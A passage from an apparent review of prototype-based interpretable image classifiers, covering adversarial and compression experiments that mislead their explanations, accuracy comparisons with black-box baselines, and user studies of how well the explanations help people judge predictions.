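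This argument requires the network and the person to match patches for the same reasons, but the condition only requires them to agree on which patches match. A person may match two pelican beaks by their shape while the network matches them by their orange colour, so the explanation can mislead even when the condition holds. The condition is also too strict in one respect, because a network that never missed a match people see could not separate sparrow species that people can hardly tell apart. Missed matches are a clear fault only when both patches show the same thing.

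### A head on the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues produce strange matches by altering a test photograph that ProtoPNet classifies correctly. They start with a prototype that the network matches to a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then add noise too faint for people to see, calculated in 40 steps to lower the prototype's similarity there and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. The noise changes each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

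The experiment used altered photographs from CUB and tested networks with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 backbones. In one printed example, the head prototype matched the stomach in the altered photograph better than it had matched the head in the original. The predicted labels stayed correct, so a user who checked only those would not have noticed anything wrong.

They also measured how often the method works by trying, for each of 200 correctly classified photographs, to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to another place. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This count is lenient, since moving one prototype to any other place counted as a success.

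Sacha and colleagues changed the image outside the box, but this noise covers the patches that the network compares, so a smaller receptive field would not by itself solve the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising", because carefully calculated noise is a known weakness of neural networks. The result proves that a high score does not guarantee a visible likeness. But cameras do not produce noise like this, so the result does not measure how often ordinary photographs produce strange matches.

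### Compressed photographs

In their other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves traces that people barely notice. They randomly picked 100 of the 200 bird species, compressed all the photographs of those species at 20% quality, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. A similar difference between classes could easily arise by accident, for example if a hospital collected its healthy and diseased cases from two different scanners.

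They then took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly, noted the best-matching prototype for each, and fed in the uncompressed originals. In the examples they print, the similarity to that prototype dropped sharply, although both versions look the same to a person. Different prototypes also scored highest, so the scores had not simply shrunk in proportion.

The accuracy figures show how much the network relied on the compression. The last column belongs to a remedy discussed below.

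| Backbone | Ordinary training, original test photos | Half the species compressed in training and test | Half compressed in training, original test photos | Random compression in training, original test photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

Accuracy rose above that of ordinary training even though compression removes detail, probably because the compression traces narrow the choice from 200 species to 100. When the traces disappeared, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. The photographs of the uncompressed species are identical in both tests, so the whole loss comes from the other half of the species, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points.

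A user would have learned none of this from the explanations, which showed bird parts next to similar bird parts. A better heat map could reveal Gautam and colleagues' yellow square because it had a specific location, but compression traces cover the entire photograph, so no box or heat map can single them out.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested only ProtoPNet, but xDNN's explanations also depend on "looks like" meaning the same to the network and to a person. xDNN's frozen VGG-16 gives some protection because it can't learn to treat compression as a sign of a class, but compression may still shift the features. xDNN takes its label from the single best match, so one strange match is enough to change the label.

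### What robustness costs

Hoffmann and colleagues see their results as a reason for caution, but they don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They think ProtoPNet's decisions are usually understandable, and that people will easily spot a flawed explanation of how a bird was classified. They worry more about medical images, where a user may hope to learn from the network what a disease looks like and has less knowledge to check the explanation against.

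They tried a countermeasure for each problem. They used adversarial training against the moving prototypes, adding harmful noise to the training photographs so that the network would learn to resist it. The share of photographs in which a prototype could be moved fell from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% with ResNet-34. But accuracy on clean photographs also fell by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8% respectively.

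Hoffmann and colleagues tried to fix the compression problem by compressing each training photograph with a probability of one half, whatever its species. The scores of the top prototypes became much steadier, though not completely, and accuracy on the original photographs stayed within two points of ordinary training, as the table's last column shows. A developer who knows the disturbance in advance can therefore reduce missed matches with little loss of accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that lighting, zoom, motion and the choice of camera cause similar trouble, and a developer would have to anticipate each of them.

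### Finding out what drives a match

Another approach leaves the network as it is and tells the user why it found two patches similar. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change one visual property of a photograph at a time and measure how far ProtoPNet's similarity score drops:

- for hue, they shift the colours;
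- for saturation, they blend the photograph with a grey version of itself;
- for contrast, they blend it with a uniform grey;
- for shape, they warp it along a wave;
- for texture, they smooth away the fine detail.

The importance of hue for one match is the score before the hue shift minus the score after it, at the same place in the photograph. The importance of hue for a prototype overall is the average of these drops across the training photographs, weighted by how well each photograph matches the prototype. Suppose a head prototype scores 6 on one photograph and 0.5 on another where a leaf hides the head. Shifting the hue lowers the first score to 4 and leaves the second unchanged. A plain average of the drops is 1, which understates the importance of hue because the second photograph had no visible head to test. Weighting each drop by the original score gives (2 × 6 + 0 × 0.5) / 6.5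 = 1.85.

One prototype shows a green patch of a spotted catbird, and ProtoPNet gave a high score to a patch from another species with quite different colours. A person would find this match strange. The importance scores attribute it to texture, contrast and shape, and hardly at all to hue, because the network had matched the dotted pattern. Another prototype seems to show webbed feet, but its scores point to hue, and the best matches from other species had red feet that weren't webbed.

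Such checks matter because nobody knows the right answer in advance. The paper's statistical check is less convincing. Nauta and colleagues compare importance scores from the training and test photographs and report tiny p-values as proof that the two sets don't differ. But in the test they name, a tiny p-value is evidence of a difference, though with 2,000 prototypes that difference could be too small to matter.

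Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each change so that all five move the latent features by the same average distance. If the backbone reacts strongly to hue, the hue shift has to be mild. The scores can therefore show which prototypes are unusually sensitive to hue, but not whether the network as a whole depends more on hue than on shape. The five properties also overlap, since smoothing the texture can blur an outline.

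### Birds explained by cars

If people can find a reason for almost any match, a convincing pair of pictures is weak evidence that the network used that reason. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, demonstrate this with ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer. They replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. With the best of three backbones, the classifier named 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% when it used bird prototypes. With the smallest backbone, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.8%.

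A plausible explanation is that the last layer only needs fixed reference points. Similarities to 2,000 car patches can determine a species, much as distances to enough landmarks determine a position on a map, whatever the landmarks are. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes are meaningful.

The car prototypes are easy to rationalise. A bird's black wing matches a black car door, and a bird's eye matches a headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Baniecki and Biecek warn that such readings are guesses prompted by the pictures, and call the tendency visual confirmation bias. It also affects users who look at genuine bird prototypes, where a resemblance is even easier to find. Patches of birds from species outside the dataset would be harder to detect than cars, and the best backbone reached 85.6% with them.

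Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because someone with full access to the model deliberately replaced the prototypes. In ProtoPNet's normal training, every prototype comes from a photograph of its own class, and the model still predicts the label by adding up prototype scores. But the experiment rules out a common defence of these models, that prototypes must be meaningful because a classifier built on them performs well.

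### Training on what people would call the same

In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) review 53 papers on part-prototype models. They describe the gap between the network's measure of similarity and human judgments of similarity as unresolved, and list PIP-Net and LucidPPN among the partial solutions.

PIP-Net's designers, Nauta and colleagues, blame the gap on class labels. In their toy example, a picture belongs to the class "happy" if it contains a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet's training pulls pictures of one class towards the same prototypes, so a single prototype could come to stand for both the sun and the dog. PIP-Net's label-free first stage is meant to avoid this. For the two altered versions of each photograph, Nauta and colleagues choose changes after which people would still call them similar. If z′ and z″ are the lists of prototype shares at the same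 place in the two versions, the loss there is

−log(z′ · z″)

If both versions of the patch give 0.9 to one prototype and 0.1 to another, the dot product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The loss reaches zero only when both versions give 1 to the same prototype.

This loss directly penalizes missed matches, at least for the alterations used in training. It does little to prevent strange matches, because it never compares a sun with a dog. The accompanying loss, which requires every prototype to appear, makes it less likely that the sun and the dog will share a prototype but doesn't rule it out.

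Nauta and colleagues test the result by measuring purity, the share of a prototype's ten best patches that contain the same annotated body part. With a ResNet backbone, purity on test photographs was 0.65 for PIP-Net, 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree. With ConvNeXt, PIP-Net reached 0.93. After PIP-Net's label-free stage alone, purity was only 0.29 with ResNet and 0.60 with ConvNeXt, so aligning altered versions of an image can't explain the improvement by itself. The choice of backbone and the later training with labels both contributed a great deal.

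Purity also doesn't measure similarity in appearance, since a red head and a yellow head count as the same part. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) shows PIP-Net prototypes that mix throats and heads of different colours. To separate them, a user sorts a few of the patches into two groups. The software then copies the prototype and retrains the two copies, one for each group, while the rest of the network stays fixed. This method addresses only the strange matches that somebody notices.

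Unfamiliar pictures also cause strange matches. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets on skin lesions and bone X-rays and found that the networks accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar, a far higher share than the original PIP-Net paper reported for unfamiliar pictures.

In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) measure appearance more directly, using two formulas designed to imitate human judgements of how alike two images look. Their network retrieves whole training images as prototypes, and its matches scored on average 17% better than those of an earlier transformer-based model. They also found that patch-based networks match poorly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of varied objects, where an input and a prototype may have no corresponding parts. However, the formulas also rely on neural networks, so they can share some of the flaws they are supposed to detect.

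### Separating colour from shape

A single patch shows colour, shape and texture together. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, split the network so that the user can see which of them matched. One branch receives a grey version of the photograph. The other receives a shrunken colour version and processes each pixel on its own, so it can't recognise shapes. At every location, the network multiplies the two results:

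resemblance = (resemblance in shape and texture) × (resemblance in colour)

A head with the right form and the wrong colour might score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the display would show both factors. A class's score is the average of the highest resemblance for each of its parts. A separate segmentation network aligns the prototypes so that each position in the list refers to the same part of the bird in every class.

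Pach and colleagues tested the split by shifting the hues of the CUB photographs while keeping their brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%, while LucidPPN's grey branch alone stayed at 80.3%. Colour does distinguish many species, so relying on it is not in itself a fault, but users could not tell from PIP-Net's patches how much its predictions depended on colour.

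Sixty online workers guessed which of two species the model had chosen, with the scores hidden. Those who saw LucidPPN's explanations were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw PIP-Net's. Random guessing would give 50%. LucidPPN's display also has aligned parts and a diagram of the bird, so the separation of colour may explain only some of the difference.

LucidPPN helps explain strange matches by showing in what respect two patches match, but it does not prevent them. The grey branch is an ordinary convolutional network, so noise or compression could still mislead it. It also leaves shape and texture mixed, as Pach and colleagues acknowledge. Because it retains brightness too, the difference between a black bird and a white one counts partly as "shape and texture".

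### Prototypes with named features

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named features such as "blond hair" and then uses only those features to predict the class. An ordinary concept bottleneck model gives no way to check whether its "blond hair" feature detects blond hair or something else, such as a bright background.

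Their network cuts the image into parts, finds the most similar prototype for each part, and takes over the features listed for that prototype. A table shows every prototype as a picture beside its features. A feature then has an explicit meaning:

"red" is present ⇔ some part looks like picture 1 or picture 2 or ...

A decoder draws the picture from the prototype's latent features, as in the autoencoder network of Li and colleagues. To ensure that the prototype contains nothing the picture lacks, the network encodes the picture again and uses the result in place of the original features:

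e′ = encoder(decoder(e))

Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the closest real image part. ProtoPNet, with its large receptive fields, offers no such guarantee.

The feature labels help prevent both kinds of failure by training the network to separate parts with different features and treat parts with the same features alike. A user can also check the table for mistakes. In an experiment with coloured digits, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the network on partly wrong labels, which gave some prototypes the wrong digit. Deleting those prototypes raised the accuracy of the predicted features from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their table entries instead raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

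The guarantee still concerns what the picture contains, not what a person sees in it. Compression traces are part of a picture, so the encoder could match on them. The experiments don't test whether people think the matched parts look alike. The method also needs feature labels, from people or from another AI model. On CUB, it treats the whole photograph as one part, so its prototypes no longer show which part of the bird made the match. It predicted the features with 90.0% accuracy and the species with 63.4%, about the same as an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

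## Do prototype classifiers lose accuracy?

A post-hoc explanation does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the classifier unchanged. A prototype network replaces the classifier, and may make more mistakes than the one it replaces. Angelov and Soares describe this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as normal in the field and present xDNN as an exception. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off necessarily exists.

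### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the effect of the prototypes, researchers have to compare the prototype network with an ordinary classifier that they train and test in the same way. On CUB, several other choices can change accuracy by more than the prototypes do:

- A stronger backbone can add eight points. The best single ProtoPNet that Chen and colleagues trained classified 80.2% of birds correctly. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, retrained the same design on DINOv2, a large vision transformer, and it reached 88.5%.
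- Pretraining on similar pictures helps. The published CUB results of ProtoTree and ProtoPool rely on a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, while most black boxes in such comparisons start from ImageNet.
- Cropping the photographs to the bird is worth about five points. ProtoPNet with DenseNet-121 scored 80.2% on cropped photographs and 74.4% on whole ones.
- Combining several networks is worth about as much. Three ProtoPNets that scored between 72.7% and 75.7% on whole photographs reached 80.8% together.
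- Altered copies of the training pictures, known as augmentation, usually raise accuracy as well.

Researchers also need separate images for choosing a model and for measuring its final accuracy. Schlinge and colleagues warn that using the same images for both overstates the accuracy.

Even a fair comparison has a margin of error. CUB has 5,794 test photographs, so the standard error of an accuracy of 80% is

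√(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,794) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point. On another sample of birds, the same network could easily score a point higher or lower. The ± figures in most papers don't include this uncertainty, because they only show how much the score varies when researchers repeat the training. A difference of less than one point on CUB is therefore weak evidence either way.

### ProtoPNet against its own backbones

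Chen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the same augmented and cropped photographs as their ProtoPNets, with three runs of each:

| Backbone | Ordinary classifier | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
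| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of both VGG networks and lowered it for the other four. Replacing VGG's ordinary classification layers may help because they hold most of the network's parameters and can easily overfit a small dataset. ResNets and DenseNets have only one small classification layer to replace.

On average, ProtoPNet was 0.8 points less accurate than the ordinary classifiers. But a developer would choose the best network of each kind, and the best ProtoPNet reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the best ordinary classifier. That difference of 2.1 points is about 120 more mistakes on the test set.

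Chen and colleagues' highest accuracy, 84.8%, came from combining three ProtoPNets on cropped photographs. They compare it with single black-box models such as B-CNN, which scored 85.1%. They do not report a result for three black-box models combined, which would be a matched comparison.

On whole photographs the gap is wider. Three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, while a single B-CNN scored 84.1% and MA-CNN, a network that learns to attend to parts, scored 86.5%. B-CNN scored only one point lower on whole photographs than on cropped ones. ProtoPNet therefore compares best when someone has already cropped the photograph to the bird. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy differed from that of the matched baselines by at most three points.

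### xDNN's results

xDNN's lead on iROADS, the road scenes, is very small. Its accuracy was 99.59%, against 99.51% for VGG-16, which amounts to about 19 errors instead of 23 among 4,656 frames. Neighbouring frames from a moving vehicle can also be almost identical. If the ten folds are random, many test frames have a near-copy in the training set, which makes the task easier for every method. Angelov and Soares don't mention keeping the frames of one drive together.

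The most informative baseline would be an ordinary classifier on the same frozen VGG-16 features. Angelov and Soares list accuracies of 94.17% for a support vector machine and 93.49% for nearest-neighbour classification, but they don't specify which features these methods used.

On Caltech-256 (30,607 pictures in 257 categories), the xDNN paper calls its model's 75.41% accuracy a world record. ResNet-101 is second in the paper's table with 75.14%. The comparison includes only networks trained without augmentation and leaves out higher-scoring methods that use context or several labels per picture. The table also cites the ResNet paper for the VGG-16 figure and the VGG paper for the ResNet-101 figure, so a reader can't trace either number.

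An earlier result contradicts xDNN's claimed record on Caltech-256. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reports 85.0% for a linear classifier on frozen features from VGG-16, the same backbone xDNN uses. That is about ten points higher than xDNN, whereas Angelov and Soares list VGG-16 at 73.2%. Simonyan and Zisserman averaged the features over many positions in each picture and joined the results from different scales, which probably accounts for some of their lead. But they trained on 60 pictures per category, while xDNN trained on 90% of the data, or about 107 per category.

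On Caltech-101, xDNN's reported accuracy is 94.31%, about four points above VGG-16's 90.32%. However, the DMR paper lists xDNN at 90.62%, which would reduce the lead to 0.3 points.

On the lung scans, the result depends on the measure:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| xDNN | 88.6% | 89.7% | 88.6% |
| Black-box baseline | 84.7% | 97.0% | 76.2% |

Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of infected scans that the model finds. At these figures, xDNN would miss about 31 of 275 infected scans and the baseline about 65, but xDNN would also raise about 28 false alarms, compared with 6 or 7 for the baseline. Moving the threshold for a positive result can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, so results at a single threshold don't establish which model is better.

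The two models probably didn't face the same test scans. Accuracy A, precision P and recall R together determine r, the number of uninfected scans per infected scan in the test data:

r = (A − R + F) / (1 − A), where F = R(1/P − 1)

The baseline has an r of 0.71, and xDNN has an r of 0.89. Averaging over ten folds could make the xDNN figure less precise, but the gap is large. Angelov and Soares appear to have copied the baseline's scores from the dataset's paper, which used a different split. They also don't mention keeping all scans of one patient in the same fold. If they didn't, the model may have recognised patients it had seen in training.

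They add that xDNN needs less data, since it reached 84.56% with 478 training scans while the baseline reached 84.0% with 537. Their table gives the baseline 84.7%, which would put it ahead of xDNN. None of these experiments shows that xDNN is inaccurate, but they provide no sound evidence that it beats a black box on the same features.

### Prototype networks compared with one another

In 2025, Schlinge and colleagues trained three part-prototype networks under the same conditions. All used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a 7 by 7 grid, with 52.5% of the photographs for training, 17.5% for validation and 30% for testing. On cropped CUB photographs, PIP-Net scored 74.0%, ProtoPNet 70.2% and ProtoPool 67.3%. PIP-Net also scored highest on the three other datasets.

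ProtoPool's published accuracy is 85.5%, so it lost 18 points when the conditions changed. The amount of training data can't explain the drop, because the usual CUB split also uses about half the photographs for training. The change from iNaturalist to ImageNet pretraining is a likely cause. Schlinge and colleagues expected lower scores because they didn't follow the training procedure each model was designed for. They also didn't train an ordinary classifier for comparison, so their study ranks the prototype networks but doesn't measure how much accuracy a network loses by using prototypes.

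Zhu and colleagues also give no accuracy for a plain classifier on DINOv2, the backbone of their best network, so their results don't show whether its prototypes raise or lower accuracy. Their prototypes are averages of clusters of latent patches. The network classified 90.8% of CUB photographs correctly, compared with 90.7% for TesNet and 89.9% for ProtoPool, which they retrained on the same backbone. Networks that differ by several points in the literature are thus nearly equal on a strong backbone.

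DAPL, which has separate attention heads, reached 81.7% on CUB with a DenseNet-161, while Lin and Wright measured 76.1% for ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues had obtained 80.1% for ProtoPNet on that backbone with cropped photographs and 75.7% with whole ones, so Lin and Wright probably didn't crop. The 81.7% version of DAPL learns from masks that outline the bird, but DAPL scored 81.6% without them, so the improvement comes from other parts of the design, perhaps just the added attention layers. A black box with the same layers would settle this, but Lin and Wright didn't train one.

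### Recent results with a matched black box

Two papers from 2026 compare prototype networks with ordinary classifiers on the same backbones. Carretero and colleagues test OPAL, the network with fixed axes for each class, and Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues test ProtoQuant. ProtoQuant freezes a trained classifier's backbone and replaces only the last layer. It represents the latent patches by a codebook, a list of learned feature vectors that serve as prototypes for all classes, and adds up weighted matches much as PIP-Net does.

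| Model | Backbone | Data | Ordinary classifier | With prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | CUB | 72.6% | 80.8% | +8.2 |
| OPAL | EfficientNet-V2 L | CUB | 84.1% | 86.9% | +2.8 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 84.2% | 85.6% | +1.4 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | 76.7% | 76.1% | −0.6 |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | CUB | 84.5% | 82.5% | −2.0 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 88.4% | 87.6% | −0.8 |
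| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | CUB | 86.9% | 86.9% | 0.0 |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 80.85% | 77.86% | −2.99 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 84.14% | 82.87% | −1.27 |
| ProtoQuant | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.70% | 80.13% | −0.57 |

Carretero and colleagues tested nine backbones on five datasets. OPAL matched or beat the ordinary classifier in 39 of the 45 cases, with an average gain of 2.9 points and a largest loss of 1.0. They chose each final model using a held-out fifth of the training images, which many earlier papers did not do. Taken at face value, these results suggest that prototypes improve accuracy.

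The baselines in the OPAL paper are weak. Its ordinary ResNet-50 classifier scored 72.6% on CUB, while the one in the ProtoQuant paper scored 84.5%. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, the scores were 84.2% and 88.4%. OPAL scores below the ProtoQuant paper's ordinary classifier in both cases. The papers may differ in cropping and other details, so these comparisons are not exact.

The results for larger networks also suggest a problem with training. On Stanford Cars, the ordinary ConvNeXt classifier's accuracy fell from 87.8% for the Tiny version to 82.1% for Base, while OPAL's rose from 90.3% to 91.4%. Larger versions of a network are normally more accurate. Carretero and colleagues used the same learning rate and 30 passes through the data for every model, which seems to suit OPAL much better than the ordinary classifiers. On ImageNet, their ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline scored 76.7%, while ConvNeXt's designers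 reported 82.1%.

Another experiment in the same paper tested a version of OPAL that kept the fixed axes but removed the competition and max pooling that tie each prototype to one place in the picture. This version averaged 90.1% accuracy across the five datasets, compared with 90.3% for full OPAL and 88.8% for the ordinary classifier. Most of the gain therefore came from the fixed axes, which an uninterpretable network could use just as well.

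ProtoQuant is compared with stronger baselines, and its results are less favorable. Across three backbones and four datasets of birds, cars, dogs and flowers, it lost accuracy in seven cases, tied in two and gained in three. The average loss was about a quarter of a percentage point. Prototypes therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on these datasets, at least when there is no limit on how many the network can use.

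### From 200 birds to 1,000 kinds of object

ImageNet is a harder test because its 1,000 categories range from flowers to furniture and share few parts. Ten separate prototypes per class would mean a total of 10,000. ProtoQuant lets classes share prototypes, and one that matched a daisy also matched patches from several other classes.

ProtoQuant's losses on ImageNet range from 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The smallest, on ViT-B/16, rises to 0.9 points when measured against the standard version of that model, which summarises the image in a separate class token and scored 81.07%. The largest, on ResNet-50, amounts to about 1,500 more errors on the 50,000 validation images. InfoDisent, which also keeps the backbone frozen, lost 13 points on ResNet-50 but only 1.3 on ConvNeXt-Large. Restricting the last layer seems to reduce accuracy more when the backbone is weaker.

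EPIC adds prototypes to a ResNet-50 without changing its accuracy on ImageNet. ProtoQuant is about three points less accurate than EPIC on this backbone but, unlike EPIC, bases its predictions on the prototypes it shows.

### The work of training

A prototype network can match a black box in accuracy and still be harder to build. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProtoViT, which needs four training stages, one more than ProtoPNet. If the first stage goes badly, accuracy falls when the third stage projects the prototypes onto real image patches.

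Schlinge and colleagues ran 50 trials per dataset to find workable training settings. They also had to start ProtoPNet's negative weights at 0 instead of −0.5, because otherwise the last layer didn't become sparse. These difficulties matter to a hospital or company that wants to train the model on its own images, for which no published settings exist.

Some newer methods need much less training. Zhu and colleagues find their prototypes in one pass through the data and adjust the backbone in five more. Janusz and colleagues report that a pass through CUB with their method, ProtoQuant, takes 11.5 seconds with a frozen backbone and 22.0 seconds when the backbone is also trained. These times exclude training the original classifier that ProtoQuant starts from.

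Angelov and Soares report that xDNN trained on the road scenes in 4.32 seconds, against 836 seconds for VGG-16, on a computer with a 1.8 GHz Intel i5 processor. The 4.32 seconds can't include feature extraction. VGG-16 needs about 15 billion multiplications per image, so processing some 4,190 training images in that time would take more than 14 trillion multiplications a second, far more than such a processor can do. Choosing the prototypes is very fast, but training also requires running every image through the backbone once.

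Once training is over, the extra cost is small. OPAL's prototype layer adds about 0.5% to the backbone's computation on average.

### Accuracy given up for better explanations

Most headline accuracy figures come from models whose explanations are long or poorly tied to the image. Accuracy often falls when researchers try to fix these problems.

ProtoQuant shows most clearly how using fewer prototypes can lower accuracy. With its full codebook and a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, the model classified 87.8% of CUB photographs correctly. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten highest-weighted prototypes for each class, accuracy dropped to 67.2%. Further fine-tuning raised it to 86.1%, which is 1.7 points below the full-codebook model and 2.3 below the black box. The drop before fine-tuning also means that the ten strongest prototypes accounted for only part of the original model's decisions.

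Whether OPAL loses accuracy with fewer prototypes per class depends on the dataset. With one prototype per class instead of five, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.3% on birds and from 90.3% to 84.9% on cars. On photographs of cats and dogs, one prototype did slightly better than five. This may be because pet breeds differ in overall appearance, while similar birds and cars differ in several small details.

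Removing unhelpful prototypes may also lower accuracy. When Schlinge and colleagues pruned the ProtoPNet prototypes that seemed to show background, accuracy on CUB fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. Accuracy varied by more than that across the four training runs, so the drop may be due to chance.

Projection, which ties prototypes to real images, lowers accuracy by varying amounts. In the *ProtoSolo* comparison, it lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Ma and colleagues report that ProtoPFormer, another network built on a vision transformer, omits projection because it lowered accuracy. They object that a prototype without projection may be far from every real patch, in which case the nearest pictures are a poor guide to it. A similar objection applies to Zhu and colleagues' averaged prototypes, because the picture shown for each is only the closest patch.

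Zhu and colleagues' prototypes reached 78.0% accuracy on CUB with a frozen backbone and 91.0% when they also adjusted the backbone. ProtoQuant does much better with a frozen backbone, probably because its backbone has already learned to tell the classes apart.

The largest losses come from attempts to make the comparisons more trustworthy. PixPNet lost 6.4 points by confining each patch to a small area of the photograph, and ProtoPNet lost about 20 points when Hoffmann and colleagues trained it to resist harmful noise. Ordinary networks also tend to lose accuracy under such training. But a user who wants a short explanation with correctly located and stable matches can't assume the losses will be as small as those in the table above.

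### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin denies only that a trade-off is necessary, so a single fair counterexample is enough to make the statement correct as worded. ProtoPNet's gains with both VGG backbones and ProtoQuant's tie with DeiT-Small provide several. Rudin's main evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features, such as criminal records, where simple models often do as well as complex ones. Photographs are a harder case, because individual pixels are not meaningful.

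On photographs, prototype networks usually lose between zero and three points of accuracy against strong baselines, and they lose more when the explanation has to be short or precisely located. These results don't fit the stronger claim that models can be made interpretable without losing accuracy in practice. The large gains that Carretero and colleagues report mostly reflect weak baselines and a training method that doesn't depend on prototypes.

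Rudin also argues that an interpretable model can become more accurate because its developers notice faults in the data and correct them. Benchmarks can't test this, since they fix the images and labels in advance. A hospital that discovers its network relies on the make of the scanner may gain more accuracy by correcting that than it loses by using prototypes. But the gain depends on whether people can notice such faults from the explanations, and in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment the explanations didn't reveal the model's reliance on image compression.

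## Do prototypes help people judge and correct a model?

An explanation matters most when the model may be wrong. A doctor has to decide whether to accept the model's label, and a developer has to find and fix faults. Prototypes could help with both tasks, since people can inspect the stored examples and object to them, but experiments with people are needed to test whether they do.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

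*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on the same tasks. Two were heat maps, from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture. The other two came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The team ran 19 studies with 50 online workers in each, 950 people in all. They hid the names of the bird species so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their own knowledge of birds.

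In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four possible classes for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Guessing would give 50% in the first task and 25% in the second. These are the results on CUB:

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
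|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the model when it was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed the model when it was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct class of four when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct class of four when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

A useful explanation makes people believe right predictions more often than wrong ones. The difference was 19.6 points with ProtoPNet, 18.0 with BagNet, 5.2 with Grad-CAM and 3.2 with ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's users still believed more than half of the wrong predictions, but that share was 13.6 points lower than with Grad-CAM. This gap is about 2.2 times the standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

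Grad-CAM did better on the distinction task, but only when the network was right. When it was wrong, people using Grad-CAM did no better than guessing. Kim and colleagues give no matching figures for the two prototype networks, so HIVE doesn't show whether prototypes would have helped people find the correct class after a mistake. Grad-CAM's score also fell to 51.2% on ImageNet photographs, even when the network was right.

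Kim and colleagues asked participants which of four Grad-CAM maps belonged to the class the network had chosen. For bird images, participants picked the right map 69.2% of the time when the network was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong. The maps must therefore have differed visibly in many cases, unlike the husky and flute maps in Rudin's complaint that heat maps for different classes look alike.

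ProtoTree's low score probably comes from the difficulty of judging whether a bird contained a given prototype, not from confusion about decision trees. Participants answered 86.5% of practice questions about a simple decision tree correctly. They also didn't have to follow a full ProtoTree explanation, which had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. They saw the model's path up to the last two branching points and decided for themselves whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present.

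Participants also rated how similar the prototypes and the matching patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, which is almost zero. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues took a negative rank correlation as the sign of agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the closest match. The correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. But the reported p-values fit a calculation on only ten points, which is too few to rule out a moderate link, so the evidence of a mismatch is much stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

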